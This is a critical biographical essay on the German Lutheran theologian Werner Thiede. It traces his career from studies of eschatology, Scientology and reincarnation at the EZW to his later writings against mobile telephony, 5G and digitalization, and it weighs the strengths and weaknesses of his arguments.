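# Werner Thiede: the career of a German Lutheran theologian, from eschatology and esotericism to the criticism of digitalization

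## Training, church posts and university career

Werner Thiede (born 1955) is a German Lutheran pastor and theologian who holds the title of adjunct professor of systematic theology at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. In the 1990s he studied sects, occultism and new religious movements for the Protestant Church in Germany. Since about 2011 he has written mostly against mobile telephony, digitalization and the hopes people place in artificial intelligence. Both subjects involve the idea of a worldview (*Weltanschauung*), a comprehensive view of reality and how to live that may be religious or secular. In *Tolle Welt oder Horrorwelt?* (Rath-Sangkhakorn, 2019), Thiede told his publisher, Rath-Sangkhakorn, that the dispute over 5G mobile networks is fundamentally a struggle between worldviews.

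In *5G expansion*, he instead explained his interest to Kern through his academic field, saying that he argues mainly as a systematic theologian. Systematic theology sets out and tests Christian teaching as a connected whole. For Thiede, applying it to mobile networks means an ethical inquiry into the view of human beings that underlies the technology. He also takes up the medical and technical objections within that frame. Both interviewers were sympathetic to his position. Rath-Sangkhakorn was selling the pamphlet under discussion, and Kern sat on the board of diagnose:funk, an organisation that campaigns against mobile-phone radiation. Their interviews are good evidence of how Thiede explained his work by the end of the 2010s, but rather weak evidence of what had prompted it some years earlier.

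The fullest account of Thiede's degrees and early posts is a paragraph inside the cover of a booklet from the Evangelische Zentralstelle für Weltanschauungsfragen (EZW), the church office where he worked from 1991 to 1996. The cover has a production stamp of 19 February 2002, so the paragraph was written no later than that. A second EZW booklet, stamped ten minutes earlier, has a nearly identical paragraph. The wording of that version must be older than the stamp, because it lists a 2001 book of his as "in press".

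Authors usually supply such notes themselves, and the two paragraphs are so alike that both probably derive from one text, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. This hardly matters for Thiede's years at the EZW, since the office was printing the dates of its own former employee and would have noticed a mistake. For his other posts, the notes are in effect his own statement, although colleagues could easily have exposed an invented degree. The notes contain nothing about why he moved from one post to the next or whether anyone listened to him.

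### Pastor, assistant, doctor of theology

Thiede first trained as a pastor. In Germany, a future Protestant pastor usually studies theology at a university, takes a church examination, and then works for two years or more as a *Vikar*, a trainee in a parish under an experienced colleague. A second examination and ordination follow. The EZW notes cover Thiede's training in a single phrase and don't give a year or a parish.

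After his training, Thiede became an assistant at the University of Regensburg. Assistants at German universities work for a professor, teach a little and normally write a dissertation. The years and the professor's name are missing here too. The first firm date is 1990, when he took his doctorate in theology at Munich, aged 34 or 35. By then he had published one book, and a study of the resurrection of the dead followed in 1991.

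That study belongs to eschatology, the part of Christian teaching that deals with death, resurrection, judgement and the end of the world. The notes do not identify it as his doctoral thesis, but it probably was, given its date and its publication in a series for research in systematic and ecumenical theology. He had specialised in eschatology as an academic before he took a job that required him to read the literature of sects.

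### The EZW, 1991 to 1996

The job came in 1991. Thiede joined the EZW in Stuttgart as a *wissenschaftlicher Referent*, a research officer, and stayed until 1996.

German Protestantism is organised into about twenty regional churches (*Landeskirchen*) rather than a single national church. Their borders largely follow those of older German states. Each has its own leadership and law and employs its own pastors. Some are Lutheran, some Reformed, and some united churches that combine the two traditions. All belong to a federation, the Evangelische Kirche in Deutschland (EKD), which runs services that it would make little sense for each church to run separately. Thiede belongs to the Evangelical Lutheran Church in Bavaria, while the EZW serves the whole federation.

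The EZW researches, documents and advises on religions, sects and worldviews. A pastor whose parishioner has joined an unfamiliar group can turn to it, as can a teacher who has to explain Scientology to a class. It did this work partly through the booklets, which it recommended on their covers for study circles, seminars and conferences, and offered singly or in bulk from its later address in Berlin. A research officer there had to write for non-scholars, who often wanted to know what to think of a movement as well as what its members believed.

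The traditional name for this activity is apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christian belief against rival views. A forerunner of the EZW between the wars was called the *Apologetische Centrale*, and the subtitle of Thiede's collected essays of 1999 presents them as contributions to practical and systematic apologetics. People in the field disagreed about how combative the work should be. Reinhart Hummel, who directed the EZW from 1981 until the mid-1990s, and so for most of Thiede's time there, had studied Indian guru movements and favoured a milder approach. He objected to the label "youth religion", which the writer Friedrich-Wilhelm Haack had popularized for new religious communities. At first he also rejected the word *Sekte* ("sect", with much of the force of the English "cult"), but he later accepted its careful use. He argued that some groups the EZW observed, including the Jehovah's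 Witnesses and the Hare Krishna movement, had become less prone to conflict over the years. Others respected or rejected this judgement according to their own view of those groups. Thiede was Hummel's research officer, but how far he shared Hummel's caution has to be judged from his books.

Nor do the notes specify which movements he covered. His publications give a fair idea. Librarians at Tübingen run a bibliography of theology, and its author page, IxTheo's *Thiede, Werner 1955-*, has a count of the subject headings they have attached to his titles:

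| Subject heading | Titles |
|---|---|
| Scientology | 10 |
| Death | 9 |
| Eschatology | 9 |
| Resurrection | 9 |
| Near-death experience | 7 |
| Mormon Church | 6 |
| Digitalization | 6 |
| Anthroposophy | 5 |
| Esotericism | 5 |
| Mobile communications | 2 |

Esotericism is the collective name for teachings that promise hidden spiritual knowledge, such as theosophy, occultism and much of the New Age movement. Anthroposophy, the doctrine of Rudolf Steiner, is closely related. The counts are rough because one title can have several headings. The figure for digitalization is probably too low, since part of Thiede's writing on technology appeared in pamphlets from small political publishers, which a bibliography of theology is likely to miss. Even so, the works that theological librarians have catalogued are mainly about death, resurrection and new religions, and less about digital technology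 than a reader of the 5G pamphlets might expect.

He kept up his connection with the EZW after he left. Nearly two decades later, in 2015, its journal, *Materialdienst der EZW*, published his article on digital acceleration, part of his new subject, digitalization. He cited the article that year in the printed notes to his radio talk *Digitale Revolution und Kirche* (Thiede, 2015).

### Bayreuth, the habilitation and the title of professor

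Thiede moved from the EZW to the University of Bayreuth, where he worked until 1998 as a research associate at an institute for the study of contemporary religious culture. The subject was close to that of his previous job, but the university had no duty to advise congregations. The EZW notes have no entry between the end of this post and 2000, when he completed his habilitation at Erlangen.

The habilitation is a qualification above the doctorate that entitles a scholar to teach a subject independently at a university. It has no real counterpart in Britain or America. A candidate normally submits a second major piece of research for expert assessment and gives a lecture to the faculty. The qualification does not come with a job. A habilitated scholar without a professorship may use the title *Privatdozent*, but usually has to go on teaching, often for little or no pay, to keep it. The EZW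 notes list Thiede as a Privatdozent for systematic theology at Erlangen. He qualified at 44 or 45, and the following year he published his study of the "cosmic Christ", a modern metaphor used in both theology and esoteric writing.

Thiede became an adjunct professor at Erlangen in 2007, according to the Munich publisher oekom's press sheet for *Mythos Mobilfunk*, his 2012 book on mobile telephony. The German title, *außerplanmäßiger Professor* (*apl. Professor* for short), literally means a professor "outside the plan", the plan being the university's list of budgeted posts. A university can award the title to a habilitated scholar who has taught there for some years with good results. An adjunct professor teaches and publishes under the university's name but earns a living elsewhere, whereas a chair holder has won a competition for a salaried post, normally has staff and funds, and represents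 the subject in the faculty.

For theologians, the main job is often in the church. FAU's *apl. Prof. Dr. Johannes Rehm* describes the career of a colleague at Erlangen, which was very similar to Thiede's. Rehm, a Bavarian pastor two years younger than Thiede, completed his habilitation at Erlangen in 2000, became a Privatdozent for practical theology in 2001 and an adjunct professor in 2007. His main job, from 2006 to 2023, was heading the *kda-Bayern*, the Bavarian church's service for the world of work.

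The parallel also lends some support to 2007 as the year for Thiede's title, since oekom's sheet is the only source that gives a date. The title itself is beyond doubt, as the research database of Friedrich-Alexander-Universität (FAU) lists him under the department of theology as *apl. Prof. Dr. Werner Thiede*.

Library catalogues provide no independent confirmation. The record *Thiede, Werner 1955-* in KrimDok, a criminological database at Tübingen, lists him as a theologian, publicist, university teacher, pastor and composer. *In Ängsten*, a collection of 80 of his own Christian songs, gives some support to the last of these. The cataloguers list their sources as Wikipedia and Thiede's own website, both as they stood on 18 March 2024. IxTheo uses the same record, so the two databases are not separate sources, and their information comes partly from Thiede himself.

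In everyday German, adjunct professors and chair holders are both called "Professor", which matters for how people read Thiede's later work. Rath-Sangkhakorn was correct to address him as "Herr Professor" and to advertise him as a professor of theology and an expert on worldviews. A reader outside the universities may still picture the head of an institute, with a research group and public money behind the claims about 5G, but nothing in the records of his career suggests that Thiede had either. His qualification in systematic theology is relevant to his argument about the picture of the human being, but not to the biology of radiation.

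### Service in the Bavarian church and retirement

Thiede's church career, which presumably paid most of his salary after 1998, is the least documented part of his working life. The publisher oekom describes him as a retired pastor (*Pfarrer i.R.*, short for *im Ruhestand*) of the Bavarian church. No reliable source has turned up for the parishes or church offices he held, the dates of those posts, or the year he retired. The Bavarian church's personnel records presumably contain this information.

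There is only weak, indirect evidence of when Thiede retired. On 19 July 2015 the national radio station Deutschlandfunk broadcast his talk on the digital revolution in a Sunday-morning slot edited by a Protestant pastor. The byline on his script is "Pfarrer Prof. Dr. Werner Thiede aus Regensburg/Erlangen", with no "i.R." (retired) and no post. Erlangen is the seat of his university, and Regensburg might be where he held a church position or simply where he lived. The missing "i.R." would fit a pastor still in service, but retired pastors commonly keep using the plain title, and Rath-Sangkhakorn also called him "Pfarrer Thiede" in 2019. Oekom's sheet is undated, and the publisher could have revised its description of him at any time after the book came out in 2012. A man born in 1955 would ordinarily have reached retirement age in about 2020 or 2021, but early retirement is common enough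 to make even that a guess.

Thiede continued to publish academic work after retiring from church service. FAU lists 22 publications under his name, the newest from 2024. The list is incomplete and counts one 2024 article twice. That article is about eschatology, the field in which he had published his study of the resurrection 33 years earlier. He wrote it for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the joint declaration by Lutherans and Catholics on the doctrine of justification.

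## Books on resurrection, esotericism and the cosmic Christ

By 2001 Thiede had published seven books, on subjects ranging from humour and the resurrection to Scientology and esotericism. The first, *Das verheißene Lachen* ("The Promised Laughter", 1986), is a theological study of humour and was published in Italian in 1989. Its title probably alludes to the Gospel of Luke, where Jesus promises those who weep now that they will laugh.

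The second, *Auferstehung der Toten – Hoffnung ohne Attraktivität?* (1991), probably his doctoral thesis, is about whether the resurrection of the dead has become a "hope without appeal". According to its subtitle, it covers the basic structures of the Christian expectation of salvation and their unrecognised relevance for religious education. Religious education is an ordinary school subject in most of Germany, which means many children never hear about the topics its teachers leave out.

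The sociologist Andreas Feige lent the worry some support in an issue of the political supplement *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* by Feige, Grom and colleagues (1993), to which Thiede also contributed. Feige observed that belief in reincarnation was growing and presumed that few people outside theology could still explain how it differed from belief in resurrection.

Thiede described two ways people avoid facing death in *Warum ich nicht an Reinkarnation glaube* ("Why I Do Not Believe in Reincarnation", 1997), a lecture that draws on the 1991 study. He said materialists make death taboo, living as if this life were all there is and losing themselves in work, possessions and ever greater speed. Believers in reincarnation do talk about death, he said, but they trivialise it because they think something in a person passes through it unharmed. He cited a 1992 survey in which only 37 per cent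 of Germans believed in any life after death, and supposed, without citing a figure for them, that nearly as many now had reincarnation in mind.

Thiede bases Christian hope on what God will do, not on an immortal part of the person. In his account, each human being lives once, and at the end of history God transforms the whole creation and gives people a new and perfected bodily life. He does not mean that graves will open and corpses reassemble, but he insists that death is a real enemy that only God can defeat.

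### Scientology, a worked example

In the subtitle of *Scientology*, the revised edition of a 1992 book, Thiede (1995) offered a choice between religion and *Geistesmagie* ("magic of the mind"). His seven-page essay in the issue by Feige and colleagues condenses the argument and makes his method easy to follow.

Thiede began with the origins of Scientology. Its founder, the science-fiction writer L. Ron Hubbard (1911–1986), had mixed in his mid-thirties with Jack Parsons, a rocket researcher who led an occult order in California. A biographer of the occultist Aleister Crowley reported that Hubbard learned magical secrets from Crowley's writings in those years. Thiede defined magic as the attempt to gain increasing control over oneself and one's world through powers that are ultimately mental, and he relied heavily on this definition later in the essay.

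Next he described the teaching, drawing largely on Hubbard's own books. In *Dianetics* (1950), Hubbard treated the brain as a perfect computer that bad data prevent from working properly. The bad data are "engrams", complete recordings of what a person perceived while unconscious and in pain. In sessions of "auditing", the client relives them repeatedly until they lose their force. An electrical device, the E-meter, supposedly registers the change. Some clients then reported memories of earlier lives. Hubbard accepted them and in 1952 presented a larger system, Scientology, in which the true self is an immortal spirit, the "thetan", that has wandered into the material universe and forgotten what it is.

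Scientology's promise of salvation follows from this description. It offers "total freedom", and at the higher levels the thetan is supposed to control matter, energy, space and time. Thiede used Hubbard's own writings to argue against this promise. Hubbard had conceded that total freedom would be an unhappy state of absolute nothingness, and had said that Scientology's actual aim was for people to live better with others and play "a better game".

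Thiede argued that a real religion relates human beings to a final, all-embracing transcendence, whereas Hubbard held that absolutes were unattainable and looked for power in a core inside the person. Thiede granted that Hubbard's system resembled ancient gnosis, in which a fallen spirit returns to its divine origin through secret knowledge. But he concluded that it was magic rather than religion, because it was a worldview aimed at mental control of all reality.

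Thiede had a practical reason to care about the label, since Article 4 of the German constitution protects freedom of belief. In June 1993 a Hamburg court had ordered the local Scientology organisation to register its sale of books, courses and E-meters as a trade, but left open whether it was a religious community. Thiede thought a higher court might well find that its ideals were merely a cover for its business interests, and deny it that protection. He also told critics who saw Scientology only as a business that they had overlooked its worldview, which he thought drove its hunger for money and power.

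Much of this is careful work, but the verdict depends on how religion is defined. Feige warned in the same issue that the concept had become ambiguous. A sociologist who defines religion by its function in people's lives could accept everything Thiede reported about Hubbard's teaching and still call Scientology a religion. Thiede was also not the first to describe Scientology as magic. Friedrich-Wilhelm Haack, the more combative writer on "youth religions", had called it the "magic of the twentieth century" in the title of a 1982 book, which Thiede cited.

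Thiede's evidence is weakest on psychological harm, where he relied on former members, who knew the organisation from inside but had broken with it. One of them, Norbert Potthoff, claimed that a staring exercise releases adrenaline and morphine and so amounts to brainwashing. Thiede adopted this claim without giving a medical source.

### Reincarnation and the Christian yardstick

Thiede's books on death openly apply Christian doctrine, which his Scientology essay, written for a general readership, hardly mentions. *Die mit dem Tod spielen* (1994) ("Those Who Play with Death") is a paperback on occultism, reincarnation and research into near-death experiences, the visions that some people report after coming close to dying. According to the review in Materialdienst der EZW (1994), the book opens with a chapter on materialism and the taboo on death. It then treats occultism as trivialising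 the next world, reincarnation as trivialising this one, and near-death research as trivialising the boundary between dying and final death. The last chapter presents resurrection as the defeat of death.

Thiede's main claim was that materialists and esoteric believers, who regard each other as opponents, share the same inability to cope with death. In his view, the occultist's beyond is only a hidden part of the world, whereas God is distinct from the world as a whole. He also argued that every experience already includes an interpretation drawn from a person's existing beliefs, so even a thousand near-death reports cannot prove that the soul survives.

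In *Esoterik* (1995), Thiede extended the criticism to the whole esoteric scene. He describes the book in its subtitle as theological reflections, and in the title he calls esotericism a "post-religious *Dauerwelle*", a pun on the word's literal meaning, "lasting wave", and its everyday meaning, "perm".

Thiede applies the method most fully in his lecture on reincarnation. In May 1996 an esoteric magazine held a congress at Neuss, near Düsseldorf, with well-known researchers who favoured the idea. He agreed to speak on condition that he could use the title "Why I do not believe in reincarnation", and he gave seven reasons.

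Three of his reasons for rejecting reincarnation are doctrinal. First, he argued that it offers too small a hope, because someone who lives many times can no longer say who they are, and the journey usually ends in an impersonal unity. He noted that Hindus and Buddhists see salvation in escape from rebirth, whereas Western believers turned rebirth into a chance for growth. Second, he argued that reincarnation conflicts with the resurrection of the body. Third, he saw a conflict with grace, because souls that purify themselves over many lives take part in their own redemption, while in the New Testament God's love is a gift that doesn't depend on the recipient's condition.

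Thiede's fourth reason was that neither the Bible nor the early church taught reincarnation. He rejected the claim, popular among esoteric writers, that Christians had believed in it until a council at Constantinople banned it in 553. The council had condemned a different idea, that souls exist before birth. He conceded that the third-century theologian Origen had favoured something like reincarnation before turning against it.

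Thiede's remaining reasons concern the evidence. When hypnotists "regress" people to earlier lives, he argued, the mind invents stories to oblige them. One Swedish maid spoke under hypnosis as a sixteenth-century lady-in-waiting, but when asked where she fetched her water, she said it came from the tap. The psychiatrist Ian Stevenson had collected cases of small children who seemed to remember other lives, and Thiede quoted Stevenson's own statement that they proved nothing, singly or together. Raymond Moody, whose bestseller had made near-death visions famous, found no sign of reincarnation in them in the 1970s. Such signs appeared only after the New Age movement had made the idea fashionable. Thiede had long followed this research, and by 1978, in his early twenties, he had asked the researcher Karlis Osis about the question in a taped interview.

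The doctrinal reasons among these seven show that reincarnation is incompatible with Lutheran Christianity, which matters because some Christians at the time were trying to combine them. But they give a non-Christian no reason to think reincarnation false, and a hope isn't true just because it is larger. The arguments from evidence could persuade anyone, but they have one weakness. When a story of an earlier life contained facts that were later confirmed, Thiede sometimes suggested extrasensory perception as the explanation, which is also unproven.

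Thiede's essay collection *Sektierertum – Unkraut unter dem Weizen?* ("Sectarianism – Weeds among the Wheat?", 1999) takes the image in its title from a parable in Matthew's Gospel. The farmer in the parable forbids his servants to pull up the weeds before the harvest, so the image implies patience as well as warning. By the following year Thiede was also looking for religion in secular thought. In an article for the centenary of the death of Friedrich Nietzsche, a famous critic of Christianity, he ascribed a "neo-religious approach" to the philosopher. The article appeared in an issue of the EZW's journal by Hempelmann, Nüchtern and colleagues (2000).

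### The cosmic Christ

Thiede returned to academic theology with *Wer ist der kosmische Christus?* (2001). Judging by its date, the book is very probably his habilitation thesis, though no record confirms this. Its subtitle refers to the "career and change of meaning of a modern metaphor".

The idea that Christ matters to the whole universe, as well as to individual believers, is old. The New Testament letter to the Colossians says that God created all things through Christ and reconciles all things through him, in heaven and on earth. The metaphor of the "cosmic Christ" is much newer, and it can refer either to the man who died on the cross or to a force not tied to any particular man. The phrase spread around 1900 among theosophists, who sought a secret wisdom common to all religions. Annie Besant, one of their leaders, used it for a divine power that descends into matter, of which the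 story of Jesus was one expression. Rudolf Steiner, a theosophist before he founded anthroposophy, taught that a cosmic Christ-being had united itself with the earth through the crucifixion. In the twentieth century the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin connected the cosmic Christ with evolution, and later the American priest Matthew Fox connected it with a spirituality of nature.

Thiede had set out his own position on this in a lecture published four years earlier. He accepted the cosmic scope and spoke of a healed and sanctified cosmos, but he rejected any teaching that makes the one historical life of Jesus insufficient. His main example was Steiner, who taught that people make good their individual sins themselves over repeated lives, and that the sacrifice of Christ removes only the damage those sins do to the cosmos. Thiede called this a halving of grace, in which Christ has a cosmic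 task but the individual becomes a co-redeemer. Similarly, he kept the esoteric term "Christ consciousness" but insisted that people owe such a consciousness to the Christian message and not to their own meditation.

### Whether an apologist can be fair

The 1994 review praised the book on death for filling a gap, especially on near-death research, and considered it even more topical after the deaths that October in the Order of the Solar Temple, an esoteric group in Switzerland and Canada. This praise is weak as independent evidence, because the reviewer signed only as "ru", and the masthead of Materialdienst der EZW (1991) lists Hans-Jürgen Ruppert as the responsible editor, with Thiede on the same small team.

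A book by another member of that team, Gottfried Küenzlen, set off a tougher debate about apologetics. *Der Neue Mensch* ("The New Man") argued that modern faith in progress, science and revolution was a secular religion with its own hope of salvation. Materialdienst der EZW reported that two newspaper critics suspected a church agenda. Ulrich Raulff, in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, agreed with the sociology but saw the book as a manual for theologians fighting substitute religions. Ludger Heidbrink, in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, thought Küenzlen sounded more like the church's sect expert than a neutral sociologist.

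The journal's reply, signed "he" and so probably by Hansjörg Hemminger, was that the critics had only guessed at these motives, since the book didn't state them, and that nobody can find an orientation in life without some kind of creed. The first point is fair, because an author's motive doesn't refute his thesis. But the journal then attributed the critics' reaction to prejudice against Christianity, so it guessed at their motives just as it accused them of guessing at Küenzlen's.

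In the preface to the reincarnation lecture, Thiede said that dialogue makes sense only between partners who have convictions of their own and don't dictate the truth to each other. He wanted to show why two hopes were incompatible, so that people could choose. He described the other side fairly accurately and quoted Hubbard and Stevenson at length. He even defended Scientology on one point, noting that the magazine *Stern* had printed Hubbard's rule that enemies were fair game without adding that Hubbard had withdrawn it. In this he was closer to Reinhart Hummel, his cautious director at the EZW, than his sharper phrases suggest.

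Thiede was less fair when he explained why people believe in reincarnation. He called the belief a flight from the reality of death and cited Sigmund Freud in support. But Freud thought that religious ideas of an afterlife, including Christian ones, served to deny death, and Thiede did not apply the argument to his own faith.

### Theology after 2001

Thiede kept writing on these subjects after he turned to technology. *Der gekreuzigte Sinn* is a Trinitarian theodicy, an attempt to reconcile belief in God with suffering. In *Grenzen*, Thiede (2018) reviewed new work on near-death research, four decades after his interview with Osis. His newest titles in the Index Theologicus include a commentary on the Book of Revelation, a comparison of Protestant and Catholic views of the Bible, and a defence of the virgin birth as intellectually respectable. In another, he argues that the message of the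 resurrection requires an empty tomb.

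## From mobile phones to digitalization: his case against technical progress

Thiede's earliest known publications on technology date from 2011, when he was in his mid-fifties. In *Technik-Gier* ("Greed for Technology"), a twelve-page article in the cultural and political magazine *Mut*, Thiede (2011) asked where this greed was leading. The same year, a magazine for German pastors printed *Die Schöpfung bewahren vor zuviel Mobilfunk* (2011), on protecting creation from too much mobile telephony. It discussed the construction of LTE, the fourth generation of mobile networks. This article is probably also by Thiede, although the library catalogue names no author.

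Thiede widened the subject almost at once. In early 2012 he offered parishes a 15-page "theological risk assessment" of the internet of the future, *Kirche vor dem Internet von morgen*. The 302-page *Mythos Mobilfunk* came out later that year. His next book, on digitalized freedom, appeared in 2013 according to FAU, and a revised edition, *Die digitalisierte Freiheit*, followed in 2014. Its subtitle refers to the dawn of a technocratic substitute religion (*Ersatzreligion*), his term for a secular outlook that takes over religion's role by promising salvation or immortality.

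*Digitaler Turmbau zu Babel* (2015) compared digitalization to the Tower of Babel, whose builders in Genesis wanted to reach heaven. Thiede later added 95 theses to an enlarged edition, the same number Martin Luther wrote against indulgences in 1517. Two pamphlets of under 90 pages followed. *Die digitale Fortschrittsfalle* was out by the autumn of 2018, when Kern interviewed him about it, and had a second edition by 2019, the year *Digitalisierung als Weltanschauung* appeared. *Digitalisierungsrisiken und Fortschrittsglaube* (Thiede 2020) then surveyed more than 60 books critical of digitalization for an academic theological journal. In it he judged the prevailing belief in progress "frightfully naïve".

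No known text explains why Thiede took up the subject, but the dates suggest that events in 2011 prompted him. That year the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO) classified mobile-phone radiation as possibly carcinogenic, Deutsche Telekom switched on LTE in Cologne, and Germans were arguing about nuclear power. Thiede used all three in *Mythos Mobilfunk*, where he complained that everyone was discussing the radiation from reactors and hardly anyone the radiation from phones.

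### Mobile telephony as magic

Thiede called mobile telephony the myth of the 21st century. He meant that people adore the technology for what it lets them do, and so accept false reassurance about its dangers. The subtitle of his book on the subject, "Critique of Radiant Reason", puns on Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*.

Much of his evidence for the adoration comes from advertising. In 2011 Telekom welcomed customers to "a new dimension" and promised film tips that came to life as if by magic. Marketing campaigns used the name "Jesus phone", and admirers of Steve Jobs called him "iGod". Thiede likened radio waves, which are invisible and almost everywhere, to the Spirit of God, but said that engineers control the waves while nobody can command the Spirit. He cited the passage in Acts in which the apostle Peter rebukes a magician for trying to buy the Spirit's power.

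Thiede's case against Scientology had also centered on control. In 2012 he granted that modern technology has left the magical view of the world behind, and claimed only that it inherited the need for control found in magic. That concession weakens his argument considerably. Phones do what their makers promise, and a customer can enjoy talk of magic in an advertisement without believing in magic. Thiede even quoted Bill Gates's forecast from the 1990s that a wireless network would be the first telephone network many regions ever had, which is a large and ordinary practical benefit.

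### Infinite progress in a finite world

Thiede put the whole argument together in a guest lecture on 22 February 2019 at the Freie Theologische Hochschule Gießen, an evangelical college. The printed version, *Von der Fortschrittsambivalenz zur digitalen Fortschrittsfalle*, begins with the Bible, where history rises and falls and its earthly course ends in catastrophe. Thiede described the modern belief in steady progress as a secular copy of the hope for God's kingdom. His example was an 1886 speech in which the industrialist Werner von Siemens promised that research would make people better and happier, and in which he had to answer critics who feared inequality and the loss of work.

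Technology had always brought drawbacks as well as benefits. Thiede argues that the drawbacks now gain momentum from progress itself, until progress does more harm than good. He calls this the progress trap (*Fortschrittsfalle*), a term Klaus Dörner had already used in a medical journal in 2002.

He then tried to show that earlier pessimists had been wise. Friedrich Nietzsche asked whether people wanted to reduce existence to an exercise in calculation, and observed in 1878 that when life speeds up, everyone judges like a traveller who knows a country only from the train. Martin Heidegger feared that technology would threaten the essence of the human being. The Lutheran bishop Hanns Lilje wrote in 1956 that technology is not ethically neutral and becomes demonic when an originally good purpose turns into its opposite. In 1969 the philosopher Georg Picht remarked that most natural scientists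 react like believers hearing blasphemy when someone doubts that whatever can be done should be done.

Lilje comes closest to describing the progress trap. But the quotations show only that the worry is old. To show that the pessimists were right, Thiede would also need to count the gloomy forecasts that failed, and he mentions none. He presents Nietzsche as a kind of digital prophet, but Nietzsche was attacking the idea that measurement can tell us everything about the world, and a person can reject that idea without rejecting computers.

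In the central part of the lecture, Thiede argued that Enlightenment thinkers had made infinite progress an axiom, citing a Wikipedia article. He then adopted an objection from the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker that whoever believes in infinite progress gives the world an attribute that belongs to God. Thiede also told Rath-Sangkhakorn that year that prudent people remember that infinity is a property of God and not of the world.

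According to Thiede, infinite progress leads naturally to the promise that technology will defeat death. Some people in Silicon Valley hope to record a mind and keep it running on a computer after the body has died. Thiede argued that this wouldn't be immortality in the religious sense, because the stored mind would be a simulated replica of the dead person, and because the earth, the galaxy and probably the whole universe will pass away, along with every computer. He had used a shorter form of the second argument in his 2015 radio talk, saying that no digital technology can save the soul if even galaxies perish.

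Thiede's argument from the perishable universe works only against people who promise eternity. A hearing aid is useful even though the sun will one day burn out, and a machine that added a thousand years to a life would be too. Governments that build mobile networks do not need an axiom of infinite progress either, since they only have to think that the next network will be better than the last. Thiede does say that promises of salvation serve to justify risks which people would otherwise refuse. If so, refuting those promises would matter in practice, but he offers little evidence that the hope of eternal life motivated ministers and companies to approve 5G.

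The replica argument is more interesting, and it can also be turned against his own hope of resurrection. If no part of a person naturally survives death, a sceptic may ask why the person God raises isn't a replica too. Christians usually answer that God, who made the person, can preserve their identity. That reply is coherent for a believer, but it relies on faith in God, rather than the logic of copying, to distinguish a resurrected person from a replica.

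### How progress turns into a trap

Thiede thought that technical progress, after two centuries of mixed results, was now reaching a turning point, where technology stops relieving hardship and starts providing luxuries such as the networked home or the self-driving car. From there, he said, progress becomes an inescapable trap. His examples were surveillance, 5G and weapons guided by artificial intelligence.

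Thiede argued that the network that connects people also traps them, because companies and secret services can watch users without their knowledge. He pointed to China, where the state was preparing to score citizens' conduct. He rejected the view that Europe was immune, because he thought the idea of infinite progress has a basic law that whatever can be done will be done.

These dangers are real, and many people without any theology share his concern. The weak point is the word "inescapable". States forbid some things that are technically possible, such as cloning human beings, and Europe's data protection law restricts practices that companies would gladly adopt. Thiede ended the lecture with a call for resistance, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. He was more careful when he told Rath-Sangkhakorn that citizens' freedom to decide was melting away month by month, which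 is easier to defend because it describes a tendency.

The line between hardship and luxury is also difficult to draw. In the same interview Thiede conceded that the speed of 5G might be useful in factories, and in *Mythos Mobilfunk* he had listed medical advice by phone among the technology's uses.

His sources for the military example are uneven. He cited a Pentagon strategy paper and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, but he also repeated a rumour from a website called pravda-tv that the US military was secretly building "SkyNet", an armed computer system that would use 5G. He labelled it as a rumour, though it was unnecessary in an academic lecture.

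### Human dignity and the refusal to weigh

Thiede thinks the deepest danger is to human dignity. In the lecture he traced the idea from Cicero, who based dignity on humanity's share in reason, to the Gospel of John, where the Word of God enlightens every person and becomes flesh in Jesus. For this step he cites his own study of the cosmic Christ in a footnote. For Thiede, people have dignity because God made them and became one of them, and their imperfection does not lessen it.

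This explains his hostility to the cyborg, a mixture of human and machine. If people must first improve themselves with technology to become what they should be, the unimproved human is worth less. Thiede calls this a quasi-religion of self-redemption. In the 1990s he had objected to reincarnation for almost the same reason.

Dignity also underlies his refusal to weigh the benefits of digitalization against its risks. Thiede rejected an industry survey's question about whether the opportunities were greater than the dangers because, in his view, the dangers concern basic rights, which nobody may trade away for convenience.

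Thiede has a point, since a government could not justify reading everyone's private letters by pointing to faster trains, but he stretches the principle too far. Article 1 of the German constitution makes dignity inviolable, whereas Article 2 allows parliament to restrict even the right to physical integrity by law, and courts then decide whether the restriction is proportionate. Every society that permits cars accepts some deaths in return for mobility. The precautionary principle in the EU treaties, to which Thiede appeals, also allows weighing, and the European Commission's guidance of 2000 calls for examining costs and benefits. Thiede himself weighed benefit against risk when he told Rath-Sangkhakorn that the benefit of 5G was out of all proportion to the risk to health.

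### The older theology in the newer argument

The lecture draws on his earlier work. Thiede borrowed the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson's idea of a basic trust that people carry from infancy. He thought people used to express this trust as faith in God and now place it in technology. For Erikson's related idea of a primal hope, he cited his own 1991 book on the resurrection in a footnote. In another footnote, he compared the digital age with the New Age movement and cited an article he had written about it in the same year.

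Thiede also continued to explain false hopes as a flight from death. In 2019 he said that the technically powerful cannot bear to remain mortal, so they repress death or try to abolish it by engineering. As before, he relied on Sigmund Freud but exempted Christian hope from the diagnosis. He also still held that any victory over death can come only from God. He quoted Paul's words to the Corinthians, "Death, where is your sting?", and said that anyone who hopes for resurrection should be immune to the salvation that digitalization offers.

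His method changed more than his conclusions. He could study Scientology through its founder's books, but digitalization has no founder or creed, so he pieced together its worldview from advertisements, ministers' slogans, journalists and, above all, other critics. For the search for immortality in Silicon Valley, he cites Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist critical of the industry, who described meeting a friend in a café who was working on it. People who want to upload their minds may well have a substitute religion, but a minister who wants faster broadband probably doesn't, and neither do most people with a phone. Thiede attributes the same worldview to all of them, which is the weakest step in his case.

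### His health claims about mobile radiation

Thiede relies on the authority of others for the empirical question of whether mobile radiation makes people ill. In *Mythos Mobilfunk* he presented the 2011 classification as a warning by the WHO and suspected that the industry privately knew about the harm. He also pointed to a rise in cancer of the parotid gland in Israel, and to Danish figures in which tumours of the brain and central nervous system rose by 40 per cent in men and 29 per cent in women between 2001 and 2010. He quoted the radiologist Heyo Eckel, who held that electromagnetic waves and radioactivity do identical damage.

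By 2019 Thiede was making stronger claims. He told Rath-Sangkhakorn that 5G would carry a hundred times as much data and perhaps cause a hundred times the radiation exposure in the street and in some homes. In Gießen Thiede quoted Karl Hecht, a professor of medicine, who expected 5G to gently grill life on earth. Thiede also cited an international appeal against 5G with more than 83,000 signatures.

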